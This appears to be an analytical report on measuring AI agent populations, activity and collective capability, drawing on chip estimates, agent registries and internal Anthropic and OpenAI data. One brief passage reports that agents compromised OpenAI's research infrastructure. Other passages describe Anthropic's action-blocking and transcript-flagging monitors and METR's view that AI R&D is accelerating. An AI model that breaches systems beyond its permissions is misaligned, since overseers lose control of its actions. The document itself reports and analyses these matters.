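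The same chips can run more agents if the models are smaller. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware factories will produce from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

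It is uncertain whether there will be work for them. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of that capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which suggests a glut. *Is a compute crunch coming?* instead suggests a shortage, with demand for tokens growing about tenfold a year and capacity, for a fixed model, growing only 3.4-fold.

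Either a shortage or a glut of computing capacity would weaken token totals as a signal. In a shortage, the chips and software that produce tokens limit how fast the totals can grow, so a slowdown might only mean that providers had run out of capacity. Anthropic has already cut usage limits at peak hours. In a glut, tokens would be cheap and customers would have little reason to avoid wasting them, as the insurer did in year 2.

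Computing capacity still limits how many agents can run. Chip sales data can therefore rule out a population above a certain size this year for a given model, but they can't establish that a population within that limit exists or that its members work together.

### Agents on the web

When an agent reads a website, the request often passes through a network operator such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which delivers pages on the site's behalf. The operator can count requests within minutes, but deciding which ones came from agents is difficult.

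Every request to a website can carry a label naming the software that sent it. AI companies' crawlers generally use distinctive names, but anyone can copy a name, so website operators also check whether the request came from an internet address the company has published. Some agents also sign their requests with a cryptographic key. For visitors that don't identify themselves as automated, operators look for signs of automation, such as the speed and regularity of requests or a browser whose technical details don't match its label.

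These methods distinguish programs from people better than they distinguish agents from other programs. A crawler collecting training data and an agent comparing flights for a customer may both come from the same AI company. Cloudflare sorts declared AI crawlers by purpose, and one of its categories, fetching pages at a user's request, is closer to agent activity. But that category also includes a chatbot looking up one fact, and an agent that controls its owner's ordinary browser can look like the owner. A published share of agent traffic therefore mostly measures software that identifies itself, and it can rise because more companies label their software.

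The number of requests isn't a good measure of work either. An agent booking a flight may load the same page 50 times because it can't find the right button. If the airline then offers a tool that agents can query directly, those page views disappear and the customer gets the booking sooner.

### Registered agents and working agents

Some agents, or their owners, register publicly under EIP-8004, a standard for recording an agent's identity on a blockchain, along with feedback from those who have dealt with it. An entry can also list a tool server, which offers tools to other agents through the Model Context Protocol. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains, based on records collected in August 2026.

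Registrations and activity were concentrated on different networks. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the feedback, with about one feedback record for every 20 identities. Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the feedback. Four smaller networks had a total of 2,328 identities and no feedback.

Only 20,922 of the identities, about 5%, listed a tool server. Jin and colleagues sampled some of these on the three networks that had the most, and checked whether the linked wallets had sent any successful transaction since January. Applying their sample results to all the tool servers on those networks gives a rough picture:

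| On BNB Smart Chain, Base and Celo | Number | Share of identities |
|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 288,498 | 100% |
| Identities that list a tool server | 16,469 | 5.7% |
| Those whose wallet has sent anything this year | About 10,400 | 3.6% |

Agents without a tool server may also be active, so 3.6% is not the share of working agents. But even the last row uses a generous measure of activity. Where an identity had no wallet, the study used its owner's, so some of the activity may be a person's. The 746 sampled identities shared 605 wallets, so several "agents" can have a single operator. Most transactions with a clear purpose moved, approved or exchanged cryptocurrency tokens, which doesn't show that anyone used the tools on offer.

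The registry also misses participants. Over 30 days, Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base, worth $639,049. The payments went to 84,314 sellers, more than twice the number of identities registered there. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether buyers and sellers were independent, so the doubts about the authenticity of earlier counts apply here too. As with payments, a count of returning customers unrelated to the seller would be more informative. Operators of tool servers could get this count from their own logs, but they don't have to publish it to be listed in a registry.

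## What does agent activity inside AI companies show before outside data do?

Data from customers, markets and websites can reflect an AI model only after its release, but the developer's own staff use it earlier. They can also run many copies of it without paying list prices, and reorganise their work to suit it. If a group of agents gains a new ability, the developer's research and engineering teams are therefore a likely place for it to appear first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can.

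METR looked for such evidence at Anthropic in autumn 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. The unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

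Outsiders have to rely on what AI companies choose to publish, so they can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

### Agents that work more hours than the staff

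Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the study used employment records, AI usage logs, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews.

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents together worked more hours than its employees for the first time. The August figure of six agent hours per employee hour counts only interactive agents, which an employee directs, while the March figure also includes agents that run on their own. Interactive agents can't have worked more than about one hour per employee hour in March, so their hours grew at least sixfold in five months. At METR's rate, time horizons grew about 2.6-fold over the same period. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says agents overtook employees in May.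 That may be when interactive agents alone did so.

OpenAI published a similar ratio a month earlier, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026):

| | Anthropic, whole company | Anthropic, research staff | OpenAI, research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per human hour, August 2026 | 6 | 19 | 3.1 |
| Agents counted | Interactive only | Interactive only | Most coding agents |
| When agents passed people | March (all agents) | – | June or later |

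The figure of 19 agent hours per human hour comes from a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Anthropic's researchers were probably not getting six times as much from their agents as OpenAI's were. Waiting time could explain much of the gap. In Anthropic's interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. If Anthropic counted that time as agent hours and the same percentage applied to researchers, their agents were active for only 3.8 hours per human hour, which is close to OpenAI's 3.1. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much the ratio depends on whether waiting time is counted.

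Even active hours don't measure output or capability. An engineer can leave ten agents working on the same bug overnight and use the one fix that works. A model that runs twice as fast does the same job in half the hours. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Staff may also run agents because the company expects it. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one employee described "eternal pressure" to move quickly and use Claude for everything. Goodhart's law can apply to a company's internal usage figures as well as its published ones.

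Security decisions can also change internal figures. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. On 7 August it restricted its Astra models further, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing capacity assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models received about 85% of the capacity Astra lost. Someone who tracked only Astra's share would have seen activity fall sharply just when OpenAI was most worried about what the model could do.

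### Adopters, non-adopters and junior hires

Measures of what employees produced are more useful than agent hours. According to the Korean summary, engineers at Anthropic were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to code) as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how much of the change came from agents by following the same employees over time and comparing 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. Adopters added much more code after they started using agents. Their colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people.

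Comparing adopters with non-adopters helps separate the effect of agents from changes that affected everyone. Suppose adopters go from 100 to 300 lines a day while non-adopters go from 100 to 150. Something else, such as a deadline, probably added 50 lines to everyone's output, so only 150 of the adopters' extra 200 lines count as the effect of agents. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic didn't assign engineers to adopt agents at random. An engineer might start using agents on the day she begins moving a large program to a new system, which produces a lot of code with or without agents. The 74 non-adopters may also do work that suits agents badly. The study is decent evidence that agents raised code output at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

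Hiring changed at about the same time. Juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. But 腾讯科技 reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and if its technical staff grew as quickly, the number of juniors would have doubled.

The timing is consistent with an effect of AI. Advertisements for junior positions dropped sharply after December 2025, and in January managers in the main technical departments began to question whether they needed juniors. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. However, a famous, fast-growing company can also attract experienced people more easily than before, and it needs some of them to lead new teams. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report,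 because Anthropic was expected to list its shares soon and investors may like to hear that its product replaces entry-level work.

What staff say about the effects of AI may also be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer this kind of question badly. The April survey asked managers what they had done, which is easier to answer than how much faster they work, but managers still had to guess whom they would have hired without AI.

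Anthropic's managers were discussing the change in hiring nine months before the public heard of it. If AI caused the change, signals inside a company can appear that much earlier than public ones.

### What "Claude leads" means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of AI research and development is done by AI, how well people and automated systems oversee agents, and how the companies divide their computing capacity. In September 2026, Anthropic released the R&D Automation Index to measure the first of these.

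The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty AI research tasks, modelling the list on O\*NET, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes level 5 as work that AI does without any human involvement. At level 4, which is what "Claude leads" means, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. The lower levels, in descending order, are work that Claude and a person do together, work in which Claude only assists, and work done without AI.

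By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

To produce these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

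Using a separate judge prevents the investigating model from grading its own report, but both models are Claude and could make the same mistakes. For example, both might overlook the hour a researcher spent thinking before writing an instruction. Having people rate a random sample of the 378 detailed categories would show how far the judge can be trusted. The outside evaluators from several organisations to whom Anthropic plans to give access to its internal data could do these ratings.

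The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how abruptly the work changed. For example, a typical task might need five human interventions in February, two in May and one in August. If the judge applies the label "Claude leads" only to tasks with at most one intervention, this task would not count until August, although most of the change happened earlier. Many tasks near that threshold could cross it together. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. Fitting a curve to a few months of data from a threshold measure is a poor way to predict a date, but METR's separate evidence of acceleration makes it unwise to dismiss the forecast.

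The index also leaves out a lot of help. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else continued at human speed, the work would go about 35% faster. That is less than METR's estimate of AI's contribution, so much of the acceleration probably comes from the larger share of work that people and Claude do together.

OpenAI also classified its agents' output with Epoch AI's list, but reported tokens instead of levels. Use had grown in every category since January, especially technical help and experiment monitoring, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI also measured success on tasks whose outcomes it could determine. Success rates had generally risen, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. For an outsider, that share is better evidence about end-to-end completion than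 the ratio of 3.1.

One of OpenAI's simplest and best measures is how many requests researchers post in a main internal channel for technical support. The number had fallen, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. Nobody asks colleagues fewer questions to make AI look good, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions hadn't moved to another channel with human helpers.

### Why the share of code says little

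The best-known figure from inside an AI company is the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering Anthropic's production codebase. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder also reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* points out that the 80% is often misread as a share of engineers, when it is a share of the code merged in May 2026.

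Google CEO Sundar Pichai told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That figure is two years old and covers all of Google rather than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's September report describes the amount of code as easy to collect but hard to interpret, because how it relates to research progress is uncertain.

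Anthropic's two figures show that a high AI share of code doesn't mean AI has replaced the same share of human work. If the average engineer's output in 2024 is set at 1, nearly all of it written by hand, output is now 8. If Claude writes 80% of that, engineers write 1.6, so they could be writing more code by hand than before even though their share has fallen to a fifth. If Claude writes 90%, they write 0.8, slightly less than before. The two figures may not cover exactly the same code.

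Code also varies widely in value. A researcher's one-line fix for an error that ruined a training run may be worth more than the 10,000 lines an agent changes to rename a function. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, contains a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

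The discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa applies the weak-link argument to code. If engineers spend half their week on other work that useful code still requires, faster coding can at most double useful output. An eightfold rise in code would therefore mean either that the new code needs far less thought, perhaps because it matters less, or that agents have also sped up the other half of the week. Code counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

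*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that are harder to inflate. One is the capital share of spending on AI research, the portion that goes to things like computing rather than staff. An agent can raise the code share at little expense by writing useless code, but a company that shifts its budget from people to machines risks its own money. The capital share would need careful interpretation, because training larger models also increases spending on computing.

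### When checking becomes the scarce step

Hochstein describes a chart in Anthropic's study that estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the study's assumed reading speed, 424 hours corresponds to about 8.5 million tokens.

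People read only a small part of what agents produce, and deciding what to read is now a task of its own. The share of interactive sessions that employees spent on "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Agents don't make it easier to decide what to read. One engineer complained that they ask for trivial help as urgently as they report serious problems.

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu describe this problem in general terms in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). The cost of having AI carry out a measurable task falls quickly as models and chips improve. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. As this gap grows, agents can do more work that nobody can afford to check. A company may release such work anyway, because it keeps the savings while customers or the public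 bear part of the cost of errors. Catalini and colleagues add that junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so companies that stop hiring them will later have fewer people able to check anything. Hochstein has the same worry about Anthropic's hiring.

Suppose a team can check 20 changes a day, and its agents go from producing 20 a day to producing 200. If the team merges everything, an observer counts ten times as many changes, whether 90% of them are sound or only 60%. From that count alone, the observer can't tell whether the agents have become much better or the manager is careless.

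The argument has limits, because some results are easy to check, such as a program with good automated tests, and agents can review one another's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that a Claude reviewer now examines every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past failures of its website and found that it would have caught about a third. That is better than it sounds, because all of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time. But copies of one model may miss the same errors, so adding more of them as reviewers may help less than expected.

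Measuring quality also takes much less work than guaranteeing it. Someone would have to check all of 10,000 changes to be sure that none is faulty, but experts can estimate the faulty share by checking 100 chosen at random. If 10 of those are faulty, the true rate is probably within about 6 percentage points of 10%. A company that published such an estimate next to its agent hours would make the hours far more informative.

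Anthropic already samples its agents' actions for safety. IT之家 reports that agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most worrying go to a person. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but it can't show how good the ordinary work is, because the reviewers see the most suspicious cases instead of typical ones.

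### Can an AI company stand for the economy?

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator of how AI will change work elsewhere. Tracking AI research itself doesn't require that extrapolation, because a handful of companies do most of the world's frontier AI development, and figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover a large part of it.

An insurer differs from Anthropic in nearly every way that affects adoption. Anthropic's employees build the agents, many of them write software, and much of their work produces results that a computer can test. The company is also growing fast enough to reassign people whose tasks disappear. One product design team, for instance, used AI to automate its writing of short website texts, then switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. An insurer with flat sales would have less other work to give such a team. So far, the changes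 inside Anthropic haven't spread far enough to show in national data. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the US labour market (Fortune, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that other companies are heading the same way. In Anthropic's interviews at 58 customer companies, the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, as Anthropic has done. In OpenAI's figures for Codex, its own staff are far ahead of other companies, which are far ahead of individuals. This could be because those behind are following later, or because software companies permanently differ from everyone else.

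Price gives a rough idea of how long the lead might be. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Few insurers would pay even $600 a day for AI for each claims handler. If the price of a given quality of AI keeps falling by about 40% a year, Zhu's main estimate, $600 of today's use will cost $60 in about four and a half years. Insurers could follow sooner, since settling a claim probably takes much less computing than AI research does.

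## Can the signals separate collective capability from better models and wider use?

Agents may finish more jobs this year than last because more people use them, prices have fallen, the best single model has improved, people are doing more of the work behind the scenes, or agents are combining their abilities better. Only the last cause is a rise in collective capability. One way to look for it is to estimate how much of the growth comes from the other causes and see how much is left over.

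### What is left after the known causes

Suppose the agents on one platform finish three times as many jobs as they did a year ago:

| | Last year | This year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Jobs, assuming 10 per user | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Share that the best single agent could finish | 30% | 48% | 1.6 |
| Jobs the best single agent would have finished | 30,000 | 72,000 | 2.4 |
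| Jobs the platform's agents finished | 30,000 | 90,000 | 3.0 |

Wider use and a better single agent explain growth by a factor of 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4. Dividing the total growth factor of 3 by 2.4 leaves a factor of 1.25, or 18,000 extra jobs this year. These may come from cooperation between agents, but the calculation doesn't establish that.

Economists know this kind of remainder well. In 1957 Robert Solow took the growth of US output, subtracted the part that more labour and capital could explain, and attributed the rest to technical change. He estimated that technical change accounted for about seven eighths of the growth in output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large remainder a year earlier, called it a measure of our ignorance. This remainder, now called the Solow residual, also contains everything that statisticians left out or measured badly,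 such as better schooling.

The platform's 1.25 has the same weakness. Lower prices might have led each user to bring 11 jobs instead of 10. A shift towards easier jobs might have raised the share of jobs finished by 5%, and unrecorded repairs by users might have raised it by another 8%. Since 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.08 is almost exactly 1.25, these changes would account for the whole remainder without any cooperation. Such changes could also hide a real gain from cooperation. If harder jobs had cut the success rate by a fifth, they would have cancelled out a real gain of 1.25 and left no remainder.

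The remainder also depends on an accurate single-agent baseline. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the length of software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, and found that longer tasks need more tokens. An evaluator who keeps last year's token limit may therefore stop this year's agent before it finishes long tasks it could now complete. If the agent's true improvement was 2.0 instead of 1.6, the remainder disappears.

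Even a company with detailed records can struggle to separate the causes of rising output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. In 28 months of data on 802 developers, output per developer rose by about 12% when someone started using AI and kept rising with continued use, nearly doubling after ten months. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the company's logs didn't record which model each developer used, and the study couldn't separate the effects of three generations of models. Each reviewer was also handling about twice as many pull requests, and the count of merged work didn't show this extra human effort.

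### Giving the same jobs to the best single agent

A better method is to take a random sample of the jobs a network attempted, including its failures, and give each one to the best single agent with the same budget. If the true success rates are 60% and 48%, as in the table, a sample of about 270 jobs would detect the difference four times out of five. The researchers would need the original briefs and files, copies of any websites and databases from the time, permission from the clients, and judges who don't know which system did the work. They would also have to count the tokens of every agent in the chain.

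Exactly equal budgets are rarely possible, because a budget includes money, time, tokens and tool use. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes treating a group's win as evidence of useful coordination only if the comparison system had at least as much of the chosen resources. By the same rule, a win for the comparison system rules out a benefit from coordination only if that system had no more of those resources than the group.

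The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In one set of tests that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single attempt by one model was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated the answer were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among the five agents' initial answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The group did better than one agent because it made more attempts, and the debate lowered its accuracy. Across nine studies, 53 of 123 apparent gains over a single attempt disappeared or reversed when compared with repeated attempts.

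*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest same-budget study here, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computing. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better, on financial analysis that divides easily into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning in which each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The platform's baseline of 48% is just above that point, which gives some reason to doubt that cooperation explains the 1.25. This evidence is weak, because the statistical model behind the 45% finding explained only about 37% of the variation.

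Other comparisons are also discouraging. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require linking several facts when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams fell short of their expert member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the agents knew who the expert was, because they compromised instead of following the expert's judgment.

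Groups of agents do better when they can use more resources. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams beat solo agents at rebuilding software but cost three to seven times as much. In a June 2025 article quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on its internal research test. It also said that such groups typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with 4 times for single agents, so the group in the test probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

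Giving both sides equal tokens may not always be the fairest condition. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), increasing a group from 1 to 128 agents raised the share of tests passed on five very hard software projects from 19.31% to 28.78%, with a six-hour limit in each case. The larger group could use up to 128 times as much computing. A single agent working step by step can't use that much in six hours, although it could make 128 separate attempts. For an urgent job, being able to use more computing before the deadline is a real advantage of a group, and equalizing tokens would remove it. A replay should therefore report results for equal token use both with and without the original deadline.

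Private information raises a similar problem. Suppose three agents have each tossed a coin, and someone asks whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them can only guess, even if they pool their results, but all three together can answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can't add information when every agent already sees the same evidence, as in most tests. In a real network, an insurer's agent and a garage's agent might each have records that the other can't see. A single agent with both sets of records might do just as well, but perhaps no company is allowed to give it both.

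Agents with different information don't necessarily cooperate well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for multiple-choice questions between agents running a freely available model, their debates did worse than random guessing among the four answers.

No published study seems to have replayed paid jobs from an open network in this way. *Diagon* (2026) comes close with an artificial labour market in which agents delegate tasks to one another. In its control condition, each agent does the tasks it would otherwise have delegated, with the same model settings and tools. This comparison measures what trading adds, but it doesn't include a condition in which the best agent does all the tasks.

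### New protocols and new models

Researchers could also check whether the amount of finished work jumps when companies adopt a new way for agents to work together. If cooperation drives the growth, that jump should be larger than the increase after an ordinary model release.

A US export control order created a good natural experiment on the effect of better models when it made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to all customers for 19 days from 12 June 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 had no clear effect on the share of pull requests merged within a week, with an estimated increase of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Five other model upgrades also had no clear effect.

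Better models may still make a difference despite these results, because about 93% of the developers' pull requests were already being merged, which left the share little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019, the developers had merged 95% themselves, often within half an hour. The share merged was therefore closer to a measure of whether developers kept their own code than of how others judged its quality. The same design would work better with an outcome that is harder to achieve, such as acceptance by a paying client.

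There seems to be no equivalent study of protocols. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agent2Agent reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support it. But support doesn't mean daily use, and organisations adopted it at different times. Hua counts eight upgrades to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between February and September 2026, so a simple comparison of activity before and after April would mix the protocol's effects with those of new models.

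Researchers could instead date each company's first real use of the protocol and compare its finished work with that of companies that hadn't started. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to Microsoft's internal rollout of coding agents. For engineers who were using the agents in one January week, it estimates what they would have produced without them, based on the output of colleagues who never used them. The data cover 461 days before the rollout and 115 days after. A protocol study would work best with companies that kept the same model version while they connected their agents, because a new model couldn't then explain a jump in finished work.

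### Switching off links at random

Random assignment would give stronger evidence. Suppose the platform blocks contact between agents on a randomly chosen tenth of jobs, and 40% of those jobs succeed instead of the usual 60%. Contact then raises these agents' success rate by 20 percentage points. This is more than the group's 12-point lead over the best single agent, possibly because a cheap specialist working alone does much worse than the best model. Blocking contact therefore measures how much a network relies on cooperation, but a replay is needed to test whether one strong agent could replace the network.

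Agents may get around a broken link by finding the same help elsewhere. If they do this on half of the blocked jobs, the measured loss falls from 20 points to about 10. Blocking all outside contact for a whole company, or for randomly chosen hours, would reduce this problem but cause more disruption. A platform owner could run such a trial, but would have to accept some failed jobs and probably compensate customers.

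Shared files can also connect agents. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that run machine-learning experiments. When its developers disabled most messages between agents, the teams kept finding improvements through a shared log of results. A trial that blocked only messages would have underestimated how much the agents depended on one another.

The closest study to this design may be *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), which compared communicating groups with isolated groups that used the same model, instructions, tools, capital and schedule. In two of the four families it tested, the communicating groups had more similar portfolios. Communication changed the agents' behaviour, but buying the same shares isn't a new ability, and it can make everyone lose money at once. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test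 that doesn't require switching anything off, because it compares agents' recorded behaviour with a shuffled version of the same data. The test could detect this kind of coordination, but not whether it was useful.

Experiments in small artificial economies also show that activity can change for reasons other than ability. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 simulated worlds with six agents each, in which agents earned energy by solving security puzzles and could give it to one another. In four worlds, agents could continue even when their energy ran out. Those worlds had 1 transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds that used the same models under the original rules. Someone who saw only the transfers might have wrongly concluded that the agents had become less able to cooperate.

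None of these studies randomly switched off links between agents doing ordinary work for paying customers, and no published study seems to have done so.

### Tracing who contributed

Researchers can also examine what each participant added to a single job. The simplest way is to remove one participant and see whether the job still succeeds. Suppose one agent draws a $200 floor plan and another corrects an error that would have made the landlord reject it. Removing either agent loses the whole $200, so this method credits each with $200, for a total of $400 on a $200 job.

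The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Here, whichever agent joins first adds nothing and the other adds $200, so each is credited with $100. With 10 participants there are 1,024 possible groups, and researchers would have to run each several times because models' responses vary, so in practice they test a sample.

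*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this idea to the steps of one agent's work. The software returns to a decision, lets the model choose again, and continues from there to see how often the result changes. In an artificial test where a failure required two steps to go wrong, it assigned them almost equal shares of responsibility (0.44 and 0.45) and assigned almost none to an irrelevant third step. That is much better than asking another AI model to find the faulty step by reading the record, which works only about 14% of the time on a standard test. But Shah checked the method only on artificial cases with known answers and excluded tools with real side effects, and physical work such as a completed house repair can't be replayed.

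Deleting an agent also leaves a gap where others expected a message. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that this gap biases the estimate of the agent's contribution, because the remaining agents face a situation that would never arise in normal work. Replacing the message with another plausible one is usually a better test of how much the original contributed.

Tracing jobs that cross company boundaries would require complete records from every participant, access to the same model versions, and safe copies of the tools. A study that did all this for paid work would be very informative, but none seems to exist.

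### People inside the network

People may be contributing even when every account appears to belong to an agent. MoltBook, a discussion platform for agents, became famous in early 2026 when its members seemed to found a religion and call for the end of humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined when they posted. Most agents' software activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person had intervened. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent.

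Timing is an imperfect test, since an agent that responds to news would also post irregularly, and a person can schedule posts. When MoltBook went offline for about 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, the irregular posters mostly returned first. This supports Li's classification, but the owners of those accounts may also pay more attention to the site. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but Li's results are a good reason not to treat an account's "agent" label as proof that no person was involved.

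The opposite mistake, recording software activity as human, is possible on RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job listings from February 2026. Software had posted 99 of them through the site's programming tools, but the site labelled the poster of each as "human". Some of that software may have been ordinary scripts, and an agent controlling a web browser would have looked like a person. The records of finished work were also unreliable, since 35 of the 37 jobs marked as completed listed no one as hired. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms and at other times before drawing general conclusions.

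Suppose the landlord's design agent pays someone $25 to measure the flat. The job would fail without the measurements, but almost anyone with a tape measure could have taken them. It is therefore more useful to ask what would have happened if the agent had hired someone else than if it had hired no one. If the plan would have been just as good, the person supplied a necessary service and the agents supplied most of the skill. An architect who spends the same ten minutes rejecting the layout and telling the agents to move the kitchen has contributed much more.

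Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction by requiring the network to set its own objectives, because patchwork AGI would be trivial if people could do any part of the work. A useful record would therefore include who set the goal, who chose the steps and who could change the result, as well as the minutes worked.

The single-agent baseline needs the same hiring budget as the network. Otherwise, a strong agent might fail the floor-plan job only because it couldn't pay a person $25 for measurements, and the network would get credit for that person's work.

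### Does it matter what caused the rise?

The case for ignoring these distinctions is strong. A hospital that can't open its patient records after a cyberattack is in the same position whether the attackers used one excellent model or 40 mediocre ones. If successful attacks triple, the last factor of 1.25 is not the main concern. Attribution also takes time. At METR's rate, time horizons double in 3.6 months, and researchers could easily need longer than that to obtain 270 jobs, rerun them and judge the results. There may be no unique answer, since better models can both attract more users and work better together.

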